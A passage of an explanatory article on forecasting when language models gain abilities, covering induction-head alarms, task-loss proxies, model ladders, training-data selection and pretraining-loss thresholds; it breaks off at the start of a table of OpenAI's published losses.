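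The jump coincided with a change in attention. A transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. In the copying task, two important heads spread their weight roughly evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one concentrated its weight on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

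To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues transferred them from the first successful checkpoint to the one just before it. They recorded each head's attention weights as the successful checkpoint processed the prompt. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's attention weights at a time with the recorded ones, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. Replacing the attention weights of up to 16 of the most effective heads at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier one already had most of the other components it needed. The researchers chose the heads on the same prompt they used to measure the improvement, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would on new prompts.

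Artificial tasks, for which the researchers knew the correct attention pattern, support the same conclusion. In one, the network had to find a few relevant cells in a long sequence. With the longest sequences, networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention weights towards the right cells, the networks learned the task almost immediately.

The Pythia tests mostly used one prompt per task because the jump came at different training steps for different prompts, even within the copying task. A benchmark score averaged over many prompts could therefore still rise gradually.

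### Hidden progress before the loss falls

If both accuracy and loss are flat, a forecaster has to look for changes inside the network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks, including binary arithmetic and graph search. On six of them, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as training compute increased, then dropped rapidly.

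For several tasks, Naidu and colleagues looked for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use, such as the carry bits in addition. They trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, to recover these results from a network's internal activity, and compared them with probes of untrained networks. On the addition task, probes could recover the carry bits at early positions before the loss fell. The researchers call such hidden progress "quiet features".

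A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also removed what the probes had found and measured the loss again.

| Task | Removed from the network | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing something random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | carry bit | below 10^−9 | 0.031 | below 10^−9 |
| 16-bit addition | bit of the first number | below 10^−9 | below 10^−9 | below 10^−9 |
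| 32-bit addition | bit of the first number | below 10^−9 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |

The networks clearly relied on the carry bit. Removing one bit of the first number did not affect 16-bit addition but ruined 32-bit addition, so a feature that a probe can find may matter only in harder versions of a task.

Quiet features are hard to use for forecasting. Naidu and colleagues knew what to look for because these tasks have known algorithms, which isn't true of most abilities that developers want to predict. Many quiet features also faded after the loss fell, so a weak signal could come from a network that hasn't started to learn the task or one that has already mastered it.

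### Forecasting the moment of emergence within a run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used an internal signal to predict when a model would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. Before models learn induction, they develop an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages, and predicted that a model would learn induction when a head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

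The models gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of training. The runs gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss matched the order equally well, but it went off a median of only 50 steps before the jump, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

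Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the range between the earliest and latest runs, and tested it on the other 15. In three more tests, Howe fixed the rule before training the new models.

| Test | What changed | Runs within the forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | only the seed | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | wider model, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 |
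| Second blind test | different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | new learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The rule had to be revised because the lead time between the alarm and the ability depends on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data per training step) made the lead time about 2.3 times as long. The new rule predicts that induction will arrive at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a window from step 5,550 to step 6,800, much wider than the original 300 steps.

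A useful alarm must also not go off when the model won't learn the ability. Howe trained 18 models that could not learn induction, for example because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the alarm never went off. But these cases were easy. In another artificial language, attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring the model's copying to improve slightly. The combined alarm never went off in the 33 runs where the model could not learn induction.

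This method depends on knowing which internal change comes before the ability, and it works only once training has started. A developer could use it to pause a run before the ability appears, but not to decide whether to begin the run.

### From small models to large ones

Of these patterns, the order in which models learn skills has the strongest evidence of holding in larger models. Liu and colleagues compared this order in every pair of their models, which came from several families and had trained on different data, and found an average rank correlation of 0.81. Even between the 410-million-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the correlation was 0.64. The order in which a small model learns skills is therefore a reasonable guide to the order in a larger one, at least for simple tasks that both eventually learn. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers defined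 "learned" relative to each model's own best score.

The early signal for induction, a previous-token head, also appears in models that Howe did not train. One OLMo-2 model had this head after 1 billion training tokens but could not yet do induction. It could by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure how long before induction the head appeared.

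There is less evidence about how much large models vary between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores on one grammar benchmark varied more, by 1.6 points.

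Stable averages don't rule out large differences between runs in individual skills. If one run in ten fails to learn a skill, three runs will all learn it 73% of the time. And if one does fail, missing a single skill hardly changes an average over many tests.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues, larger models learned the easier skills more reliably, so today's large models probably have all the elementary skills in those tests. If chance still matters at that scale, it would matter for the skills a model can only just learn, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

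If models do learn some abilities abruptly, even a perfect forecast of the average score could mislead a developer who trains the largest model only once. In the invented example, the average at the fourth size is 63, but a single run will score either 90 or 0. A forecast of a 70% chance of scoring 90 would be more useful.

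## Forecasting from the probability given to the right answer

Larger models may give the right answers more probability than smaller ones do, even when all of them score no better than guessing on a test. A tester shows the model a question followed by the right answer and records the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. Multiplying these gives p, the probability of the whole answer. The task loss is the average of −ln p over the answers, usually adjusted for their length. It is a common proxy metric, a quantity that changes while accuracy is still at chance. A forecaster who uses it has to predict the larger model's task loss and then estimate the score that corresponds to that loss.

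### From probability to accuracy

The researchers behind the mirage argument later examined, with a larger group, why this conversion is hard on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, scored five families of language models on twelve benchmarks. For each question and each family, they calculated how strongly the score on that question correlated with training compute. They repeated this for every quantity a tester calculates on the way from the model's probabilities to a mark of right or wrong. These are the approximate results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions:

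| Score on one question | Calculation | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | ln p | 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | p | 90% |
| Its share among the listed options | p divided by the sum over all options | 40% |
| Brier score | squared differences from the true values | about the same |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right answer has the largest share, otherwise 0 | fewer still |

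Turning a log-probability into a probability keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlation doesn't change. The correlation drops sharply when the tester divides that probability by the total for the listed options, because the score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The Brier score, which the mirage paper used as a smoother measure, doesn't restore the correlation. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same ordering of these measures in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

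An invented question with four options shows how a model can improve by one measure and get worse by another.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Loss on the right answer | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Share of the right answer | 50% | 40% |
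| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.415 | 0.615 |
| Mark | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer four times as much probability, so its loss is lower. But it gives one wrong option more than six times as much, so it misses a question that the smaller model got right. With four options, a model is always correct if the right answer has more than 50% of their combined probability, and always wrong if it has less than 25%. Between those limits, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. With 40% on the right answer, the model is correct if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%.

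Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the average for the wrong options stays the same, but a question the model had right is marked wrong if the second option overtakes the right answer. A forecaster therefore can't calculate accuracy from averages alone. However, their correlations are for single questions. The score on a whole test averages hundreds or thousands of questions and can follow a smooth curve even if many of the questions don't.

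The same study found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, which is a reason to be careful with a falling task loss in the flat region. For example, a larger model asked for the capital of Australia may give more probability to every city on the list because it has learned that the answer is a city. If all four probabilities grow tenfold, the loss on the right answer falls by 2.3, but the model still picks the same option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They leave open whether such trends would extrapolate, since models that give the right answer the same probability can give wrong answers probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude.

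### Compute to task loss, task loss to accuracy

Most forecasters use a simpler method and learn how accuracy varies with task loss from existing models. They fit one curve that predicts task loss from compute and another that predicts accuracy from task loss, then use the first curve's output as the second's input.

Meta used this two-step method to forecast the ARC Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, the company first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. It fitted a straight line relating compute to the task loss of the best-sized model for each compute budget, then an S-curve relating task loss to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the final model used 3,800 times as much compute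 as the largest run used to fit the line.

The second step required much less extrapolation, however, because Meta also fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models. These had used more compute than the small runs and had trained on different data with a different tokenizer, and they provided scores at low task loss. A developer forecasting an ability that no existing model has would lack such points. The published result also covers only one benchmark.

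Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on eight benchmarks without using larger models from another family. They trained a ladder of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four training lengths (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). They used the ladder to predict the results of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two target models.

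For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues applied the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to the task loss per byte of the right answer, fitting its constants separately for each benchmark. For the second step on MMLU, with L for this task loss, their S-curve was

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

which gives:

| Task loss | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
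| Accuracy on MMLU | 27% | 28% | 30% | 36% | 48% | 65% |

Lowering the loss from 1.6 to 1.4 adds about one point to the score, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 17. The proxy is attractive because a forecaster can see the loss falling steadily long before the score rises much. But the constants in the S-curve have to be fitted to results from the ladder models. By the fitted formulas, the smallest of these has a task loss of about 1.4 and the largest about 0.9, so their scores already range from near chance to almost 40%. Bhagia and colleagues also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the fit from degenerating on tests where the small models do badly. That point sets the curve's ceiling, which can't be estimated from early scores.

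The chained forecasts missed the targets' actual scores by these amounts:

| Benchmark | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The worst result was on ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta's forecast had worked well. The first step overestimated the task loss on this benchmark by 7% to 9%, which made the predicted score too low. Replacing task loss with loss on general web text reduced the ARC errors but made the forecasts worse on most other benchmarks.

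A forecaster can get some warning of such failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the second-step error for the 7B model. They had already left two of the ten benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, out of the main forecasts because both were noisy.

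The error also depends on how far the ladder is from the target model in compute. When the ladder used 0.1% of the 7B model's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Predictions from the full ladder were within 3 points of a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but were less accurate on the ARC tests.

Accuracy depends on the wrong options too, so Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that compares the right answer with the alternatives. Such a proxy is closer to accuracy, which makes it easier to convert into accuracy but also harder to extrapolate. In the second step, the new loss reduced the average relative error from 3.6% to 2.75%, but small errors in the first step now mattered much more. On PIQA, which has two options, the new loss is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%, so the whole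 range of interest is only 0.04 wide. On MMLU, the error of the chained forecast rose to 9 points for the 7B model and 10 for the 13B model.

### When the whole ladder is at chance

The ladder forecasts above were based on comparing the probabilities a model gave to the written-out options. Bhagia and colleagues also tried having the model answer with a letter. Small models often score at chance in this format, so the ladder gave no usable points for the second step.

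The target models scored at chance early in training. Their scores rose rapidly at around step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B model, then climbed slowly. For each model, the rapid rise came at nearly the same step on every benchmark. This suggests that the model was learning to answer with letters, since it is unlikely to have learned the material for all the tests at once. An S-curve could not fit the scores over the whole of training, and the two models followed different curves, so they scored differently at the same task loss.

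Bhagia and colleagues therefore fitted a separate S-curve to each target model, using its own checkpoints from after the rapid rise. They needed checkpoints from up to halfway through the 7B run and a quarter of the way through the 13B run. Combined with the ladder's forecast of task loss, these curves predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points. The ladder could forecast the loss with little compute, but converting that loss into a score required training the target models partway.

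### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, argues for predicting accuracy directly from compute with the formula −ln Q = A/C^α, without predicting loss first. The researchers tested this on their own models, fitting each method to the smaller runs and testing it on the larger ones. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%. The two-step method had an error of 6.7% when the second step was a straight line and 6.4% when it was an S-curve.

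They attribute the difference to compounding, in which the second step amplifies the error of the first. On the MMLU curve above, an error of 0.05 at a task loss of 0.8 changes the forecast by about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss that includes wrong options on PIQA, an error of 0.6% in the first step for the 13B model became 2.9% in the score. But errors can also cancel. On Social IQa, the errors for the 7B model were 4.3% in the first step and 4.7% in the second, but 2.0% when they chained the two.

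Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a direct fit and found it much worse than fitting in two steps, with average errors of more than 30 points. The two studies are hard to compare. The earlier direct formula had seven constants and only 16 finished models to determine them, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve didn't change with model size. The Apple researchers fitted two constants to many more models. They also kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed in the main comparison and forecast at most 6.7 times beyond their largest fitted run, whereas the ladder's targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest model.

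The Apple researchers later let the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D vary separately, with

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The average error was 1.8 points on runs held out because they used a lot of compute or had the most tokens per parameter.

Both methods need models that have already left the flat region, and for a forecaster whose models are still in it, this matters more than the choice between them. The direct formula needs models that score at least five points above chance, and the two-step method needs models on the rising part of its S-curve. The two-step method has the advantage that these models can come from elsewhere, as Meta's did. A direct fit to compute can't use outside models as easily, because models trained with a different recipe may need a different amount of compute to reach the same score.

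### Choosing between training sets

Developers often want to know only which of two training sets will produce the better large model. They can answer this without converting the proxy into a score, as long as it ranks the small models in the same order as the large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, with three seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that looked better with small models was also better at 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs predicted correctly is called decision accuracy, and random guessing would get 50%.

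When scores were averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million parameters gave the right choice about 80% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues also fitted eight versions of a scaling law, mostly variants of the two-step method, to results from several model sizes. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of a single size.

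Continuous measures such as the probability of the right answer gave decision accuracies above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, with 0.01% of the target model's compute. The gain over accuracy was clearest on the programming tests, where the small models' scores had been almost useless for choosing. On the tests where plain probability helped, measures that subtract or divide by the probability of wrong options were no better than accuracy at small scales. This fits the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues that wrong options weaken the link between scores and compute.

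*Signal and Noise* helps explain why the proxy works. It divides the spread of scores across models by the typical fluctuation between late checkpoints of one model. Suppose that small models trained on different texts score between 24.5% and 25.5% on a four-choice test, and that each score fluctuates by 0.5 points. The spread is then only twice the noise. If their task losses range from 1.30 to 1.42 and fluctuate by 0.005, the spread is 24 times the noise, and the ranking is much less likely to be due to chance. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The study also found that predictions improved with averaging the results of several late checkpoints and with switching from accuracy to a loss-based measure.

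A measure with a high ratio separates the models reliably, but not necessarily by the ability of interest. *DataDecide* includes two cases where the probability of the right answer misleads. First, on two mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, decisions stayed close to chance whichever measure Magnusson and colleagues used for the small models. Decisions became more than 80% correct only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability, so the small models could predict the large models' probabilities but not their scores. Second, when the small models had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy usually became the better guide, and decisions based on probability sometimes got worse. A developer who can train trial models that score well above chance should therefore go back to the score itself.

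### Scoring a worked solution

One reason for the failure on mathematics may be that the probability of a short final answer is a poor indicator of whether a model can work out that answer. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured the probability of a full solution instead. They had a leading model write out its reasoning for each question and then measured a small model's loss on that text. Their method, rBridge, gives more weight to the tokens the leading model was more confident in, so that line breaks and stylistic choices count for less than the steps of the argument.

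The wording of the reference text mattered. An earlier method had included phrases such as "Final Answer:", which are rare in ordinary text, and the small model's loss on them was a worse predictor of large models' performance. Using only the reasoning made the reference text more like the pretraining data. The loss on this text was on average 75% lower than on the benchmarks' own answers.

Koh and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters on the same data and compared them at intervals from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They used R² to test how well each measure on the small model tracked the large model's score on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming. An R² of 1 would mean that the fitted curve explained all the variation.

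| Measure on the 1B model | Average R² with the 13B model's score |
|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.19 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 |
| Token edit distance | 0.38 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answer | 0.49 |
| Loss on the written reasoning | 0.87 |
| The same with weighted tokens (rBridge) | 0.87 |

The probability of the right answer did worse than accuracy here. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy fell as the large model improved. Nearly all the gain came from using the reasoning, since the weighting raised the average R² only from 0.867 to 0.874.

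These fits used the 13B model's own scores, so they show that a relationship exists but are not forecasts. Koh and colleagues came closer to a forecast by fitting the relationship between a 1B and a 7B model on one training set and applying it unchanged to another. They predicted 8.2% for the 7B model on GSM8K, where it scored 8.3%, and 54.3% on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 44.6%. This method still requires training one large model first, but small models are then enough to judge further training sets. In the *DataDecide* collection, rBridge chose the better training set 80.8% of the time using models of under 100 million parameters, and the other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to do equally well. That test covered only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder benchmarks were too noisy at this scale.

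A measure that works within one training run may fail when comparing unrelated models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their performance on six hard benchmarks. Rankings by rBridge had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the true order, about the same as the 0.36 for loss on general web text. On another hard test, described in a later section, log loss ranked models with near-zero scores no better than chance.

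Patel and colleagues also start from worked solutions, but they record more than the probability of each token. For example, they note whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely and how uncertain the model is at that point. Ten such measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 candidate proxies, all computed in a single pass through the text. A combination of these proxies, fitted on four benchmarks and tested on the other two, reached an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single proxy. Which single proxy worked best varied from one use to another.

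On the *DataDecide* collections, one of the 80 candidates gave a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Choosing as well by test scores would require trial models with about 10,000 times as much compute. However, the best of 80 candidates on a fixed set of outcomes would probably do less well on new ones.

Patel and colleagues also forecast the final scores of OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model, from checkpoints in the first eighteenth of its training. Across ten multiple-choice tests, the typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss on web text and 5.5 for one from training steps. The method did worse on OpenBookQA, where it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from training steps was almost exact. All ten tests were of the easier kind, and the forecasts followed a single model through training. Patel and colleagues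 have not shown that the method can predict scores on hard reasoning tests, or that its trends continue from small models to larger ones.

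## Pretraining loss as the predictor, and the search for thresholds

A forecaster who uses the probability of correct answers as a proxy has to measure it separately for every test. Pretraining loss is simpler to use because developers already record it for every model. Some researchers have proposed that a model gains an ability when its loss on general text falls below a fixed value, whether it reached that loss through size or through long training.

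If models with equal loss have equal abilities, a forecaster can use loss in place of model size, data and compute. But to forecast an ability that no model has yet, the forecaster would also need to know the loss threshold below which that ability appears.

### How different models reach the same loss

The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues shows how models of very different sizes can reach the same loss. For a loss of 2.2, it gives:

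| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | never reaches 2.2 | – |
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.9 × 10^21 |
| 6 billion | 130 billion | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 32 billion | 56 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 |

If an ability required a loss of 2.2, a developer who trained every model on 56 billion tokens would conclude that the ability required 32 billion parameters, while one who used 1.6 trillion tokens would conclude that 1 billion were enough. The smallest model levels off at a loss of about 2.22, no matter how much text it is trained on.

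This could explain why some small models have abilities that researchers first saw in much larger ones. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on MMLU. LLaMA trained on about a trillion tokens and GPT-3 on about 300 billion, so the formula gives almost the same loss for both (2.02 and 2.00). LLaMA used a quarter of the compute. Better filtering of LLaMA's training text probably helped too, and the formula doesn't account for it.

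### Twelve tests plotted against loss

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University tested the idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, each for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and scored it on six English and six Chinese tests. When they plotted the scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve for each test. So a small model late in training scored about the same as a large one early in training if their losses were equal.

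Checkpoints from unfinished runs differ slightly from finished models because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and let each complete its own learning-rate schedule. These models also largely followed a single curve on each test.

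As an outside check, Du and colleagues read the losses and scores of four LLaMA models off the graphs in Meta's paper. At most points, models with the same loss again had similar scores, except that the largest model did worse than the smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its graphs, which would distort the early points most. The comparison covered question answering and common sense, so it supports the claim about equal loss but doesn't test whether the same thresholds exist in other models.

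Du and colleagues also discuss two related studies. Xia and colleagues had called perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, a strong predictor of how well models learn from examples in the prompt. Their evidence came from one family of models, OPT, and some of the BIG-bench tasks. Gadre and colleagues fitted a power law relating perplexity to the average error over many tasks. Written in terms of loss L, such a law has the form

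average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε is the error of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. An average can be predictable even if its parts are not, and Lourie and colleagues found no clean linear trend on most of Gadre's tasks.

Pretraining loss predicts test scores even though the answers to any one test make up a tiny part of ordinary text. Du and colleagues point out that pretraining loss differs from the loss on an answer. Pretraining loss is an average over documents whose individual losses vary, and a test question may resemble nothing in the training text. A likely explanation for why it still predicts scores is that models trained on the same mixture of data learn roughly the same things in the same order. Their average loss then indicates how far they have progressed, even on skills that contribute almost nothing to the average.

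### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

On eight of the tests, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag and the reading test RACE, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on any of these four.

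Du and colleagues were surprised to find the same threshold for all four tests. However, the tests cover only two kinds of task, exam questions and word problems, each in two languages, so the evidence is less broad than it sounds. MMLU and C-Eval could also share a threshold because the models were learning to answer exam questions in the required format. But RACE uses a similar multiple-choice format with worked examples, and its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer, while the exams require knowledge from school and university courses.

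The correlations suggest that scores at losses above 2.2 were not equally flat on every test. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the score rose every time the loss fell. The correlation was −0.996 on TriviaQA but only −0.80 on MMLU, where guessing makes the order of the early checkpoints' scores random. The same checkpoints gave −0.975 on GSM8K, and that correlation should have been weaker if GSM8K scores had been just as random above the threshold. GSM8K scores were probably rising slightly before the loss reached 2.2, at a level too low to notice on the graph. The model writes out its answers on GSM8K, so lucky guesses don't hide its occasional successes.

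To test whether scoring answers as right or wrong had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option also began to improve only near the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was already falling at higher losses, but until the threshold it did not drop below 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

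This is good evidence against the view that the scoring cut-off alone causes the jump, but something measurable may still change earlier. The loss on the text of the right answer can fall while a measure that compares the options stays flat, as described in the previous section.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition on the basis of these results. An ability is emergent if models with lower pretraining loss have it and models with higher pretraining loss don't. With scores rescaled so that chance is 0, they write

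score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. If the amount of data is fixed and loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ the loss of an infinitely large model and N₀ and α fitted constants, the ability appears at

N = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The formula converts a threshold in loss, η, into a threshold in model size. Researchers can't calculate η from the formula and have to find it by training models whose losses fall above and below it.

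### Changing the training data

Equal loss implies equal ability only under certain conditions, the most important being that the models train on the same data. Suppose developers measure loss on a mixture of half prose and half code. One model has a loss of 2.0 on prose and 1.0 on code, and another has 1.8 and 1.2. Both average 1.5, but the first is better at code and the second at prose. Such a difference is unlikely unless the models were trained on different mixtures.

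*Small-Scale Experiments* calls the relationship between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence". It cites the results mentioned earlier from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which also hold across changes in tokenizer and training settings. The paper assumes this correspondence in order to compare model designs, where developers can keep the data the same. Over several years, developers usually change the data too, so a threshold measured on an old data mixture may not apply to the new one.

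Even if models with equal loss have equal abilities, an ability could still get worse and then better as loss falls. PaLM's scores on Hindsight Neglect would then form a U-shape when plotted against loss instead of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* accordingly says that the abilities of models with a given loss are often hard to know in advance.

Du and colleagues list three studies with less favourable results. Tay and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss but different architectures can perform differently after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Liu and colleagues found differences related to model size and training algorithm. Shin and colleagues found that when the training text changes, a model with low perplexity isn't always good at learning from examples in the prompt.

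Du and colleagues reply that two of these studies tested models after fine-tuning, whereas their own tests used only prompts. They add that Liu's theory applies only to models near the lowest possible loss, which large language models had not reached. This is a fair defence of their results, but developers train their models further before releasing them, so fine-tuning matters for anyone forecasting what a finished product can do. Du and colleagues themselves say that training models to follow instructions can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests with a threshold. The value of 2.2 therefore applies to models that have had only pretraining.

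Even for such models, 2.2 is not a general constant. Du and colleagues explain that loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, so losses from models trained on different datasets aren't directly comparable. The first table in this section shows the problem. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that a 6-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.2 after 130 billion tokens, but Du's models of that size still scored near chance after several hundred billion. Du and colleagues suggest scoring all models on one public text and adjusting for vocabulary size.

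### Forecasting a threshold before any model crosses it

Du's results would help a forecaster if somebody else had already found the threshold. A developer who knows that word problems require a loss of 2.2 on a particular data mixture can use a scaling law to estimate when a new model will reach that loss. Finding the threshold doesn't require a large model, since a small one trained for long enough will also cross it.

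The developer with the best model in the world has no such help. To cross a new threshold, its model must reach a loss that no model has reached before, and making the model smaller than the best size for its compute doesn't reduce the compute needed. In the first table, the 1-billion-parameter model needs about twice as much compute as the 6-billion-parameter one. Du and colleagues accept that extrapolating the scores of models with higher loss can't predict every ability. They also say there is no guarantee that new thresholds exist at larger scales.

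A rough estimate of the threshold isn't much use, especially at low loss. Under the Hoffmann formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times as much compute. Lowering it from 1.9 to 1.8 takes about 70 times as much, because the loss is closer to its floor of 1.69. An error of 0.1 in the estimated threshold could therefore be the difference between the ability appearing in the next model and appearing several generations later.

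The loss forecast can also be wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When the researchers tried only four combinations of training settings at each scale, the scaling law wasn't visible. They needed 256 combinations to fit an accurate law. The paper also warns that small errors compound when a forecaster extrapolates the loss. A forecast of an ability from a loss threshold includes this error, plus the uncertainty about the threshold.

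### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mostly from training better "compressors". A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which it assigns probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. Results from public models give the argument some support. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a linear relationship between how well these models compress text and their average benchmark scores. But a straight line has no threshold, so a linear relationship can't hold for an individual test over a range that includes the region where scores stay flat.

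OpenAI measured loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on internal code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below gives the geometric mean probability of the correct next token, calculated from those values.

| Log-perplexity | Model or forecast | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
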